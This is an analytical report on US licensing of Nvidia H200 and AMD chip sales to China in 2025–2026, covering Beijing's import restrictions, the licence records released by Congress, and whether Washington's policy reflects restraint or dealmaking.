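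The first sizeable deliveries became public in August. Two people told the Financial Times that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The NDRC had to approve each purchase, which James (2026) called import licensing in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The Financial Times reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but in May The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* had given a limit of 75,000 per licence.

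Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of their allowances outside the mainland. Regulators told them they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border, and use them there, according to The Standard. This permission was worth little in the short term. The companies had no data centres in Hong Kong, as Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* pointed out. Electricity was another obstacle, because an H200 draws up to 700 watts and 600,000 of them would need about 420 megawatts before cooling.

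By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there. At full use, they would provide about two-thirds of the processing power that Epoch AI expected from Huawei's entire 2026 output. The table lists the main figures on permissions, deliveries and stock.

| Date | Figure | Who gave it | Official? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Over 400,000 H200s approved for three companies | Four people, to Reuters | No |
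| 24 February 2026 | No H200s sold to China | David Peters, US Commerce Department | Yes |
| 22 April 2026 | No H200s exported to China | Howard Lutnick, US Commerce Secretary | Yes |
| July 2026 | Permissions for possibly fewer than 200,000 | The Information | No |
| July 2026 | "Minimal" exports | Jeffrey Kessler, BIS | Yes |
| August 2026 | About 10,000 each delivered to ByteDance and Tencent | Two people, to the Financial Times | No |
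| August 2026 | About 500,000 H200s held by Nvidia, mainly for China | Financial Times | No |
| November 2026 | About 10,000 each for several large internet companies | One person, to Reuters | No |
| November 2026 | About 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong | Two people, to Reuters | No |
| November 2026 | $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October | Nvidia | Yes, from the company |

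None of the official figures comes from the Chinese government, whose ministries did not answer Reuters' questions. Congress was questioning the policy, so the American officials had a reason to stress how few chips had reached China. But they spoke on the record, and press reports agree with them.

AsiaOne reported Nvidia sales of $2.4 billion, which would buy about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each. That is enough for several companies to get 10,000 chips each, but far fewer than the estimated Hong Kong stock of 600,000. If that estimate is right, Nvidia had probably not yet sold most of those chips, which is consistent with the August report that it was holding about 500,000 itself.

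### Which explanations fit

Lutnick told the Senate that Beijing was blocking purchases to keep Chinese companies' investment "focused on their own domestic industry", according to The Standard's *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*. If he was right, Beijing should have been strictest where Chinese chips were good enough and more lenient where they were not, which is largely what happened. According to Fudzilla, companies stepped up tests of chips from Huawei and its Chinese competitor Cambricon during the April ban, and regulators later turned companies away from the H20. Regulators allowed some H200s for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and tried to reserve inference for domestic products. The proposal to tie H200 purchases to a quota of Chinese chips is hard to explain except as a way to support Chinese chipmakers.

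Beijing was probably thinking more about Chinese chipmakers' future sales than Huawei's current ones, because Huawei could not meet demand in 2026 anyway. Chinese chipmakers need to know that they will have buyers when they expand production, and letting in a million H200s would have made it easier for those buyers to put off switching to Chinese chips.

Washington had already stopped H20 sales once, and it could do the same with the H200. A government that feared another cut-off would also restrict Nvidia chips most in services that have to keep running and growing. Training is safer, because a company can train a model on Nvidia chips and later run it on Chinese ones. But the same fear could justify stockpiling, since chips keep working after a ban. Chinese companies had bought H20s for that reason in early 2025. Beijing passed up a large reserve by keeping 600,000 H200s out of the country.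 It evidently worried more about companies continuing to rely on Nvidia than about running short of chips.

Beijing's conduct is consistent with both fear of a cut-off and a wish to help Chinese chipmakers. A reliable American promise of long-term supply would reduce that fear but would not help the chipmakers, so Beijing's response to one would help show which motive matters more. Washington has not offered such a promise, and its record since April 2025 would make one hard to believe.

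Security concerns explain less of Beijing's response. They fit the August 2025 notices, which were strictest about government work, and the American tracking proposals made such concerns reasonable. They fit the later decisions less well. A chip with a backdoor would be as dangerous in a Hong Kong data centre as in Shanghai, yet regulators encouraged companies to use H200s in Hong Kong and let ByteDance and Tencent each bring 10,000 into the mainland. Even a remote off switch would matter to Beijing mainly because it would give Washington another way to cut off supply.

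Beijing may also have refused weaker chips to get stronger ones. China was pressing for Blackwell sales in September 2025, according to Gizmodo. Washington approved the H200 about four months after Beijing began discouraging the H20, so Beijing could have concluded that refusing worked. Reuters still considered bargaining a possible motive in January 2026. But Beijing then restricted the H200 too, and continued to do so through three meetings between Trump and Xi without obtaining Blackwell. Its customs officers were also looking for smuggled chips, which would include Blackwell, and a government that mainly wanted the best Nvidia chips would have had little reason to look for them.

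Lutnick's July 2025 remark about keeping Chinese developers "addicted" struck some senior Chinese leaders as "insulting", and three regulators stepped up their efforts in response, according to the Financial Times report summarised in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*. Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders* noted that talk of addiction recalls the Opium Wars, in which Britain forced China to legalise opium. Notebookcheck dated the first guidance to within a week of the remark, which fits this account.

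Offence alone would not explain why Beijing restricted the H200 six months later, or why it was still doing so in November 2026. A source close to the regulators, quoted by Fudzilla, said the speech gave them "one more reason" to promote Chinese chips, which seems about right. Lutnick had also told Beijing that the sales were meant to make China dependent on American chips, so even an official who took no offence could conclude that China should avoid relying on them.

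Beijing therefore acted mostly because it wanted to protect domestic chipmakers and feared a cut-off. The other motives probably affected the timing and tone of its actions. The limited permissions it granted in August 2026 reflect a competing goal, which Goel (2026) identifies as helping China's leading AI companies keep up with American rivals.

### What Chinese companies wanted

A company that buys H200s gets faster training and software its engineers already know. If Washington later stops sales, the company suffers, but so do China's other AI developers and its chip industry, and each buyer has little reason to consider the harm to others. ByteDance or Alibaba could therefore want hundreds of thousands of H200s while the government reasonably wanted them to buy fewer.

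The companies still wanted the chips despite Beijing's restrictions, and prices give some idea of how much. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. That is roughly $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, about four times the $27,000 Nvidia had reportedly been asking. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Washington still barred, cost more than 20 million yuan. Small numbers of H200s were reaching the mainland through intermediaries, who took some of the money that could have gone to Nvidia.

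Companies also looked for Nvidia products that both governments might allow. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complied with the American controls. The cards' combined list price was over $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 each. The companies placed these orders about a year after the CAC made them cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, so they evidently thought Beijing might treat this product differently or were willing to take the risk.

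### How chips abroad lowered the cost of refusal

Chinese companies could still use Nvidia's technology while Beijing kept H200s off the mainland. They could rent computing power from foreign data centres, including on newer chips that Washington would not let Nvidia sell to China, and smuggled chips provided further access. Beijing could therefore reserve much of the mainland market for Chinese chips while China's leading developers did some of their most demanding work abroad.

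Foreign data centres were an imperfect substitute for importing chips. Renting abroad left Chinese companies at least as exposed to American policy, because Washington could restrict their access to the data centres, and companies with sensitive data could not always send it abroad. Beijing's tolerance of this arrangement suggests that it cared more about protecting domestic chipmakers than about avoiding all reliance on American technology. A company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia still depends on Nvidia, but it leaves the market for chips in mainland data centres to Huawei and its Chinese competitors.

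The H200 was harder to use abroad. Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China* reported that Chinese regulators had told companies to use their H200s only overseas, while the American licences required use inside China. Blockport is a weak source, and it dates the licences to December 2025, months before Reuters reported them. The conflict is still plausible, because BIS's January rule did not open sales to Chinese-owned data centres in other countries. Using the chips in Hong Kong could satisfy both governments, since American export controls treat it as part of China but it lies outside the mainland's customs border. That might explain why so many chips ended up there.

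In November 2026 BIS introduced a licence requirement for foreign data centres that serve Chinese-owned companies. If those companies lose access to the data centres, keeping chips out of China will hurt them more, and Beijing will have more reason to let them use the H200s in Hong Kong. However, it can no longer count on Nvidia to send more.

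## How many sales did Washington license, and why did shipments stop?

Washington licensed far more chips than Beijing let in. By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that exporters had asked to sell. Nvidia sold at most about a fifth of the H200s those licences covered, and in November it told investors it had stopped shipping them.

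### The licence records

These figures became public under a provision of ECRA. Licence applications are normally confidential, but the chairman and the senior minority member of the responsible committees can demand them, along with the conditions and supporting evidence, as the Office of Rep. Meeks pointed out. A committee can then publish them if it decides that secrecy would go against the national interest. By July 2026, BIS had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications, according to The Standard. On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish the records, and its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, released them the same day.

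A BIS summary dated 11 May lists 3,444,160 chips requested and 879,868 approved, in 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) gives the same totals, rounded. The figures cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X from December 2025 through May 2026. *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China* (Mark, 2026) divides the approvals into 579,868 H200s and 300,000 AMD chips. It is a blog post, but its two numbers add up exactly to the BIS total.

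All four buyers the committee highlighted are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of companies it links to China's military. The amounts come from Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu, a search and AI company | 43,000 | 4.9% |
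| BYD, a carmaker | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All other buyers | 607,868 | 69.1% |

The four companies received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent. Chris McGuire found it "astonishing" that companies with this label had received such a large share, and doubted that the Commerce Department had conducted a serious security review. But the label does not disqualify a buyer under the January rule, which relies on BIS's own blacklist. The Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). McGuire's objection is strongest for Tencent, the largest of the four buyers, because it already had the label when he criticised the rule in January.

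Mast was more worried about two little-known firms listed in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, which he called "smuggling fronts". The New York Times found that both had empty offices and connections to companies under American sanctions, and neither replied when CNBC asked for comment. Mast said it would be a tremendous concern if BIS had approved sales to them. BIS apparently did approve sales to Maginfra. Forkast cites a Reuters report of 14 July that Washington had cleared the firm to receive H200s.

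This evidence casts doubt on how Nvidia and AMD assessed the risk of diversion in their applications, though it doesn't prove that anyone diverted a licensed chip. According to the committee, both companies rated that risk as "low" in every application. Identical ratings cannot help officials decide which customers to examine more closely.

### What "Approved, not shipped" means

BIS's decision records mark the approved licences "Approved, not shipped", meaning that the exporter had permission to send the chips but had not sent them when BIS compiled its summary. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) noted that the documents do not confirm any deliveries. Chips could have shipped later, since the summary was six months old when the committee published it.

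The label fits officials' statements to Congress that year that there had been no H200 sales by February and "very few" shipments by July. It also fits a Reuters report of 14 May, three days after the date of the summary. According to The Next Web's account of that report, Washington had cleared about 10 Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but none had received any.

The press count of 10 firms is also compatible with the official count of 21 applications, because Nvidia and AMD apply separately and one buyer can appear in several applications. At the reported limit of 75,000 chips per firm, ten firms could buy 750,000, but BIS gave Baidu and BYD much less than the limit. Alibaba got exactly 75,000. Tencent's 150,000 is twice the limit, probably because the committee included licences for Tencent's subsidiaries.

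The total is probably now higher than 879,868. In July Reuters reported further approvals for a unit of the telecoms company ZTE, for Maginfra and for a subsidiary of the software company Kingsoft, all after the date of the summary.

These later licences may help explain the H200s in Hong Kong. American export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Nvidia would have needed licences for the roughly 600,000 chips that Reuters' sources said were there. The 579,868 licensed by May, plus the July approvals, could cover nearly all of them. If so, Nvidia had used most of its licences to move chips as far as the mainland's customs border. That is hard to reconcile with its statement that it made only "limited shipments", unless it was counting only the chips it had sold.

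### How closely BIS examined the applications

The Information's three sources said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, similarly concluded from the records that BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny."

BIS did not address the alleged pressure when CNBC asked about the records. A spokesperson said Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals, and that several agencies consult on decisions. The Commerce Department pointed to the January rule and its extra security requirements. Nvidia said the process had taken more than half a year and produced strict conditions and limited volumes.

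The dates do not quite support Nvidia's account. Nvidia applied on 19 December 2025 to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent, 11 days after Trump's announcement and almost four weeks before BIS relaxed its review policy. The BIS summary came 143 days after that application, which is less than five months. Nvidia may have been counting preparatory work or the approvals that followed in the summer.

BIS had approved about one in four of the chips exporters requested, which Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, said did not look like approving everything "willy nilly". But the January rule would have required most of that reduction anyway. It caps exports of each chip at half of its American sales, a limit CNAS had estimated at the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s for Nvidia and AMD combined, and exporters had requested 3.4 million chips.

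CNAS estimated that the cap left AMD room to export the equivalent of only about 40,000 H200s. If Mark's breakdown is right, BIS approved at least seven times that many AMD chips. AMD may have sold far more MI325Xs in the United States than CNAS believed, or BIS may have licensed a quantity that AMD could ship only as its US sales grew. The H200 approvals fit within the cap, since 579,868 is about two-thirds of the 850,000 that CNAS estimated for that chip.

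### What the companies sold

The table brings together the sales that Nvidia and AMD reported from the start of 2025.

| Period | Product | Revenue from China |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter to April 2025, before the licence requirement | Nvidia H20 | $4.6 billion |
| August 2025 to January 2026, under licence | Nvidia H20 | about $60 million |
| October to December 2025 | AMD MI308 | about $390 million |
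| Quarter to July 2026 | Nvidia Hopper chips | under $890 million |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Nvidia licensed Hopper chips | $2.4 billion |

The July 2026 figure is an upper limit, because Nvidia said only that these shipments were less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue. The company's best quarter under the new policy therefore brought in about half as much as the weaker H20 had in the weeks before the April 2025 letter.

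At the reported price of $27,000, the July quarter accounts for at most 33,000 H200s and the October quarter for 89,000. Together they make at most 122,000, or 21 percent of the H200s that BIS had approved by May. A higher price would lower both the total and the percentage. McGuire spoke of the chips that Chinese military companies had "received", but his figures were for approvals, and deliveries were far lower. Rasgon called the H200 shipments "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market.

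### Why Nvidia stopped

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the second week of November 2026, and Colette Kress, the finance chief, replaced him on an interim basis. On an earnings call on 17 November, she announced that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and that its forecast included none. According to AsiaOne, she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The company later said that it had stopped "despite receiving some licenses", which suggests that Washington had not simply withdrawn its permission.

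Several explanations are possible, and Nvidia has confirmed none of them:

- China was not admitting the chips. Nvidia had little reason to send more while hundreds of thousands waited in Hong Kong. The industry analyst Patrick Moorhead blamed Beijing's import limits for the low sales.
- The sales had become a political liability in Washington. Congress was investigating how Nvidia's chips reached China through smugglers, and every further licensed shipment would have invited more questions.
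- The business was not attractive enough. Nvidia was paying the 25 percent tariff out of its own profit, and the same factories could make Blackwell chips for customers elsewhere.
- The company's new leadership saw the matter differently. Huang had lobbied for these sales for months, and Kress may have been less willing to defend them.

China's import limits are the best explanation for the low sales, but they had been in place all year, and Nvidia had still sold $2.4 billion of chips in a single quarter. Nvidia may have filled the small orders that Beijing allowed in the summer and then had none left. In that case, the halt need not have been a political decision. The committee's disclosure came two days after Kress's announcement, so it could have influenced the halt only if Nvidia saw it coming. The pressure continued in early December, when Huang answered lawmakers' questions for nearly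 12 hours and acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, Mark reported.

### The November rule on remote access

Two days before Kress spoke, BIS announced a rule on the chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The existing controls mostly concerned where chips went and who owned them. The new rule took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which means BIS put it into force and will consider public comments afterwards.

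An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. BIS defines "significant" as a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 12,000,000. For the H200, with its TPP of 15,832, the sum is:

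12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide Chinese-owned customers with up to 757 H200s without exceeding the threshold. Nvidia sells the chips in servers of eight, so the limit is 94 full servers. A B300, the full-size Blackwell chip, scores about 60,000, so the limit for that chip is about 200.

Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites that function as one. Suppose a company rents Chinese customers 400 H200s in Malaysia and another 400 in Singapore. Each site provides a TPP of about 6.3 million, well below the threshold. If the company links the sites to share work and copy data, they count as one site with a TPP of about 12.7 million. According to Morrison Foerster, the control also applies if a data centre bought its chips for other customers but later serves Chinese ones above the threshold.

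Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS regulates the movement of goods, so its main threat against a foreign operator is to cut off the operator's supply of chips. That should worry a company planning to expand, but it may matter less to one that has all the chips it needs. Morrison Foerster also thought some of BIS's claims about the legal status of existing rentals could be challenged. An exemption covers the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

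A separate part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence for ordinary shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The rule also formally repeals most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had declined to enforce since May 2025.

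The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not write any of the rule. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the drafting to the two bodies that ordered the rule, the Treasury Department and the White House's National Security Council, which coordinates security policy. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The agency did not explain why others wrote it. The White House may have lost patience with BIS, or BIS may have wanted people to know that the rule was someone else's idea.

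The H200 policy did not change. The January rule still provides for case-by-case review under the same conditions, and the Commerce Department cited it on 19 November as the basis of its approach. The tariff and the bar on selling Blackwell chips to China also remained. BIS had approved 75,000 H200s for Alibaba to use inside China. Those chips have about 99 times the computing power that now triggers a licence requirement when a Chinese company rents it abroad.

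Chinese companies could rent Blackwell chips abroad, but the January rule at least limits what they can import.

### What Congress might do

The main bill on these sales is the AI OVERWATCH Act, H.R. 6875, which Mast introduced on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks after Trump approved the H200. It borrows from arms sales law, which has the government notify Congress before a major sale. The draft covered any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Fifteen other Republicans cosponsored it. When David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, attacked the bill, Mast replied that Sacks was free to advise the president to sell H200s and added, "I advise the opposite," according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

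The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026. The committee's version would also ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). Particle.news' *U.S.-Approved Nvidia H200 Shipments Stall at China’s Border* adds that the bill would revoke existing approvals, including the H200 licences, until the administration submitted a national security strategy.

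Accounts of the bill differ on what happens if Congress does nothing. The Congressional Research Service described it as barring certain licences unless Congress approved each one. According to Forkast, Congress would have 30 days to pass a joint resolution blocking a licence. The bill sets two thresholds of chip power, so the two descriptions may apply to different chips. Because the president can veto a joint resolution, opponents would probably need two-thirds of both chambers to block a sale the president supported, whereas they would only need to prevent a majority if Congress had to approve each sale.

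Supporters have tried to attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee included it in a package of amendments to the 2027 act and advanced the act in July by 18 votes to 9, Forkast reported. Negotiators could still remove it before the act becomes law. A year earlier, negotiators on the 2026 act dropped a provision that would have given American customers priority for advanced chips, although members of both parties supported it.

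In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee also approved a group of other bills to close what members of both parties saw as loopholes in the controls on AI technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026). After the disclosures in November, many more Republicans signalled support for tighter controls, as Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* noted. They had little time left, because any bill not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

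## Was this restraint or dealmaking?

Beijing's import limits kept the chip sales small, so the results of those sales are weak evidence of what Washington was trying to do. It may have been looking for a way to coexist with a rival, or making trades one at a time for whatever it could get. If the administration wants coexistence, we should expect it to keep the policy when relations get worse, since the policy matters most then, whereas if it is making trades, we should expect it to drop the policy as soon as it gets a better offer.

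### What the two readings mean

Restraint is a school of thought about America's role in the world. RAND's *Implementing Restraint* (2021) describes its realist version as a strategy of cooperating more with other powers, keeping fewer forces abroad and ending some security commitments. Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2024), who interviewed 16 restrainers for *Competing Visions of Restraint*, define a restrainer as anyone who wants much less American military engagement in East Asia, Europe or the Middle East. One way to reduce that engagement is to try to settle conflicts of interest with rivals. The definition does not cover trade in technology, and restrainers disagree deeply about China. Realists among them worry about the balance of power, so a restrainer could easily oppose selling China advanced chips.

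The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that promotes restraint, applied the idea to China in *A Restraint Approach to U.S.–China Relations*, written during Biden's presidency. The paper argues that the United States can't restore its former dominance and should settle for "mutual coexistence, compromise, and balance among the great powers". The two countries would still compete, but within agreed limits and with clear understandings on technology. China would have to reciprocate, partly by abusing trade and technology rules less. The paper says the strategy would probably end if China refused to reciprocate in most areas.

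Accommodation is a narrower idea. In a paper of that name for the restraint-minded think tank Defense Priorities, Graefrath (2026) defines it as making concessions to rival powers to avoid conflict. Graefrath considers it most attractive when the rival's aims are limited and the issue is vital to the rival but matters much less to the United States.

In *A U.S.-China Grand Bargain?* (2015), Charles Glaser proposed that the United States stop promising to defend Taiwan in return for China settling its maritime and land disputes peacefully and accepting a long-term American military role in East Asia. China's concessions mattered because they would show that its aims were limited. Without them, China might decide that the United States lacked resolve and push for more. Glaser still thought the choice between this bargain and conceding Taiwan unilaterally was close, so accommodation does not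 strictly require a matching concession. It also does not require a military withdrawal, since Glaser assumed that the United States would keep its Asian alliances.

Scholars call dealmaking "transactionalism". *The rise of transactionalism in international relations* (Bashirov and Yilmaz, 2020), a study of Turkey's dealings with the European Union, defines it as a preference for bilateral relations, and for short-term wins over long-term foresight. A transactional government measures its gains against the other side's and does not base policy on values. The definition also excludes reciprocity, which seems odd for a policy built on exchange. Bashirov and Yilmaz may mean that each deal stands alone, so a favour in one earns no goodwill in the next.

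Rhodium Group makes a similar distinction between two kinds of export controls. Foundational controls are meant to hold back China's chip and AI industries for the long term, the main example being the limits on chipmaking equipment. Transactional controls, like the short-lived restrictions on chip-design software, are meant to be bargained away. Rhodium Group found it hard to say which kind the H20 control was.

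### Five tests

Both readings predict that Washington will ease some controls, so the easing alone can't decide between them. These tests look for things on which they differ:

- What aim did officials state? Accommodation should come with talk of lowering the risks of rivalry, and dealmaking with talk of a price.
- Did anyone give a matching concession? A dealmaker needs one. An accommodating government can do without, but would value one that showed limited aims.
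- Did the decision create a rule or channel for managing the rivalry? Restrainers want these, while a dealmaker has no particular need for them.
- Was the decision durable? A rival can rely on a concession only if it expects the concession to last.
- Did the decision fit the rest of American policy towards China at the time? Accommodation should show up in several areas at once.

| Test | H20 reversal, July 2025 | Revenue share, from August 2025 | Blackwell refusal, autumn 2025 | H200 approval, December 2025 |
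|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Magnets; keeping Chinese developers on American technology | Money for the government | National security | Competing with Huawei; money for the government |
| Matching concession | Probably faster magnet licences | Payment from the companies, nothing from China | None sought, as far as is known | Payment from the companies, nothing known from China |
| Rule or channel | None | None with China | None | A published American rule, but no channel with China |
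| Durability | Weak; the licence requirement stayed | The 15 percent share was informal; the tariff has lasted | Held to November 2026, though no law requires it | The rule has lasted, though BIS can amend it |
| Consistency | Mixed; Washington eased some controls and prepared others | Poor; a payment does not reduce a security risk | Fits the equipment controls, but not the concessions of the same week | Conflicts with the official strategy on sensitive trade |
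| Closest reading | Dealmaking with Beijing | Dealmaking with the companies | Neither | A plan to compete, with a company deal attached |

The H20 reversal is fairly hard to classify because officials defended it both as a trade and as a way to compete with Huawei. The evidence for a trade is better because some of it predates the reversal. As the London talks ended in June, Lutnick said that American export measures would "come down" as China approved rare earth licences (Lawless and Moritsugu, 2025, *U.S. and China agree on framework to resolve trade dispute*), but he did not say which measures.

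An exchange can also be a form of accommodation, as Glaser's bargain would have been. But very little can be inferred about China's long-term aims from magnet licences, because Chinese officials can slow approvals again whenever they like.

The reversal could have been a trade even if the US had not imposed the ban as leverage. A former official said in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that Chinese military exercises near Taiwan in August 2022 had created an "enabling environment" for the first letters restricting Nvidia's chips. The exercises added urgency to steps already well under way. The tariff fight probably did the same for the H20 ban in April 2025.

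The revenue share is clearly a deal, but Washington made it with Nvidia and AMD, so it is weak evidence of what Trump wanted from China. It is better evidence of how he treats companies that need something from the government. One commentator in Fortune (2025) called the 15 percent an "add-on" to a decision already made as part of the trade truce. The administration had promised the licences three weeks before it asked for the money, which supports that view.

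The Blackwell refusal fits dealmaking worst. Trump had a chip that Chinese buyers would consider, a meeting with Xi and a company asking him to raise the subject, but his advisers talked him out of it. He may have been holding out for a better offer. IAPS noted that no law stops the administration from extending the H200 policy to Blackwell, and thought doing so would be consistent with its behaviour so far. But Trump met Xi three more times in 2026 without approving the sale.

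Restrainers could try to claim the refusal to export Blackwell as an example of restraint, since they want limits on competition and withholding the best chips might be one. However, Washington set this limit unilaterally, to protect an American lead. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* describes the approval of the H200 and the refusal of Blackwell as a compromise between camps in the American debate, which is probably the best account of how Washington arrived at this limit.

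The H200 approval is the hardest to classify. China is not known to have given anything in return, so it was not a deal with Beijing unless the terms were private. It could have been accommodation, and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations called it both a "unilateral concession" and part of "a more dovish approach". But the only detailed account of the deliberations is about beating Huawei, a goal Washington would hardly pursue to improve relations with China. The 25 percent charge then added a deal with the companies. This classification depends heavily on one unnamed source, and a record of officials discussing the truce when they chose the H200 could change it.

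### The case for accommodation

Supporters of this reading can first point to Washington's other actions at the time. The tariff truce has lasted, with extensions, since 2025. The United States suspended its Affiliates Rule and put off other measures. *Trump Administration Weakens "Aggressive" Export Controls and Threatens National Security*, a newsletter article, relays a Financial Times report that the administration had decided to lift "aggressive" strategic export controls. Trump also blocked a US stopover by Taiwan's president and halted arms sales to the island, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. After his Beijing summit in May 2026, he warned Taiwan against seeking independence and said he did not want to travel 9,500 miles to fight a war.

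On this view, the chips were one of several concessions on matters Beijing cared about, and none required anything immediate in return. The Quincy Institute's strategy begins with steps to moderate the rivalry that involve little risk or sacrifice, and allowing sales of a weakened chip like the H20 might qualify as one. Channels for managing the rivalry eventually followed, including the AI dialogue of September 2026. The H20 reversal had prompted talk of something much larger, according to the headline of Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025), but nothing on the scale of Glaser's proposal had emerged by November 2026.

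Official language also softened. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), published shortly before the H200 announcement, looks forward to a "genuinely mutually advantageous economic relationship with Beijing". It rejects global domination as an American goal and calls the outsized influence of larger, richer nations "a timeless truth of international relations". Accepting that influence means accepting some strength in America's rivals. According to Brookings' *How China reads the 2025 U.S. National Security Strategy*, the strategy avoids portraying China as an existential challenger and emphasizes ideology less than Biden's did.

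But the same document, which describes Trump's foreign policy as "restrained without being 'dovish'", is poor support for selling AI chips. It says that trade with China should be "balanced and focused on non-sensitive factors", and a chip that needs a national security licence is plainly sensitive. It calls for American technology and standards to lead the world in AI, and for a military balance in Asia that favours the United States. It also offers better access to American technology to countries that "align their export controls with ours". An ally that had done so might reasonably have asked why Washington was loosening its own controls.

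Nadia Schadlow, who served in the first Trump administration, told the Hudson Institute that she saw no dovish shift and no significant change in Trump's approach to China since his first term. Chinese analysts cited by Brookings attributed the strategy's change of emphasis to a new ranking of American interests rather than a "softening of competitive intent". The softer language mostly concerns ordinary trade and avoiding war.

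The chip decision also fits Graefrath's conditions poorly. Accommodation works best on an issue that is vital to the rival and of limited importance to the United States, and AI chips are nearly the opposite. American officials of both parties had treated the lead in AI as a central interest since 2022. China clearly wanted computing power, but it turned away most of the chips it was offered, so the concession is unlikely to satisfy a grievance or remove a cause of war.

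Washington also did not say it was accepting Chinese strength. Lutnick had spoken of addicting Chinese developers to American technology, and many Chinese commentators regarded the H200 as a Trojan horse meant to make China dependent, according to The Star's *Does Trump’s Nvidia chip flip reveal anxieties on both sides* (2026). If Washington meant the sales as a conciliatory gesture, its explanation gave China reason to distrust them.

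So Washington may well have been accommodating China on Taiwan and tariffs without the chips being part of the same policy. Linking them would require evidence that officials approved the chips to avoid conflict with China. The public record has some such evidence for the H20, since magnets and the truce were under negotiation at the time, but very little for the H200.

### The case for dealmaking

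Trump's own account of haggling with Huang over the government's share of chip revenue is the best evidence that this was dealmaking. A government trying to reassure China had no obvious reason to tax the sales it was allowing. Dong calls the resulting policy "revenue-for-access".

Officials' stated reasons for their H20 decisions also changed with the bargaining between April and August 2025, while the security risk hardly changed. William Reinsch of CSIS said American regulators were now working on a "pay to play" basis. He noted hints that Trump also wanted a one-on-one meeting with Xi, which would be a near-term personal gain.

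The reversals also fit dealmaking. Because BIS kept the licence requirement on the H20, Washington could sell the same concession again or take it back. Jennifer Lind, an international relations specialist at Dartmouth College, told Fortune that the August deal showed that "political whim and personalist politics", rather than careful calculation about China's military power, were deciding what gets banned.

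However, shifting explanations are weaker evidence than they first appear, because a divided government also produces them. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) described "wider disarray over China" in Trump's team. Rhodium Group noted that the White House, the National Security Council and BIS lacked a well-coordinated technology policy, and that some officials were drafting new restrictions while others loosened old ones. Some of the contradictions may come from officials who wanted different things and spoke on different days.

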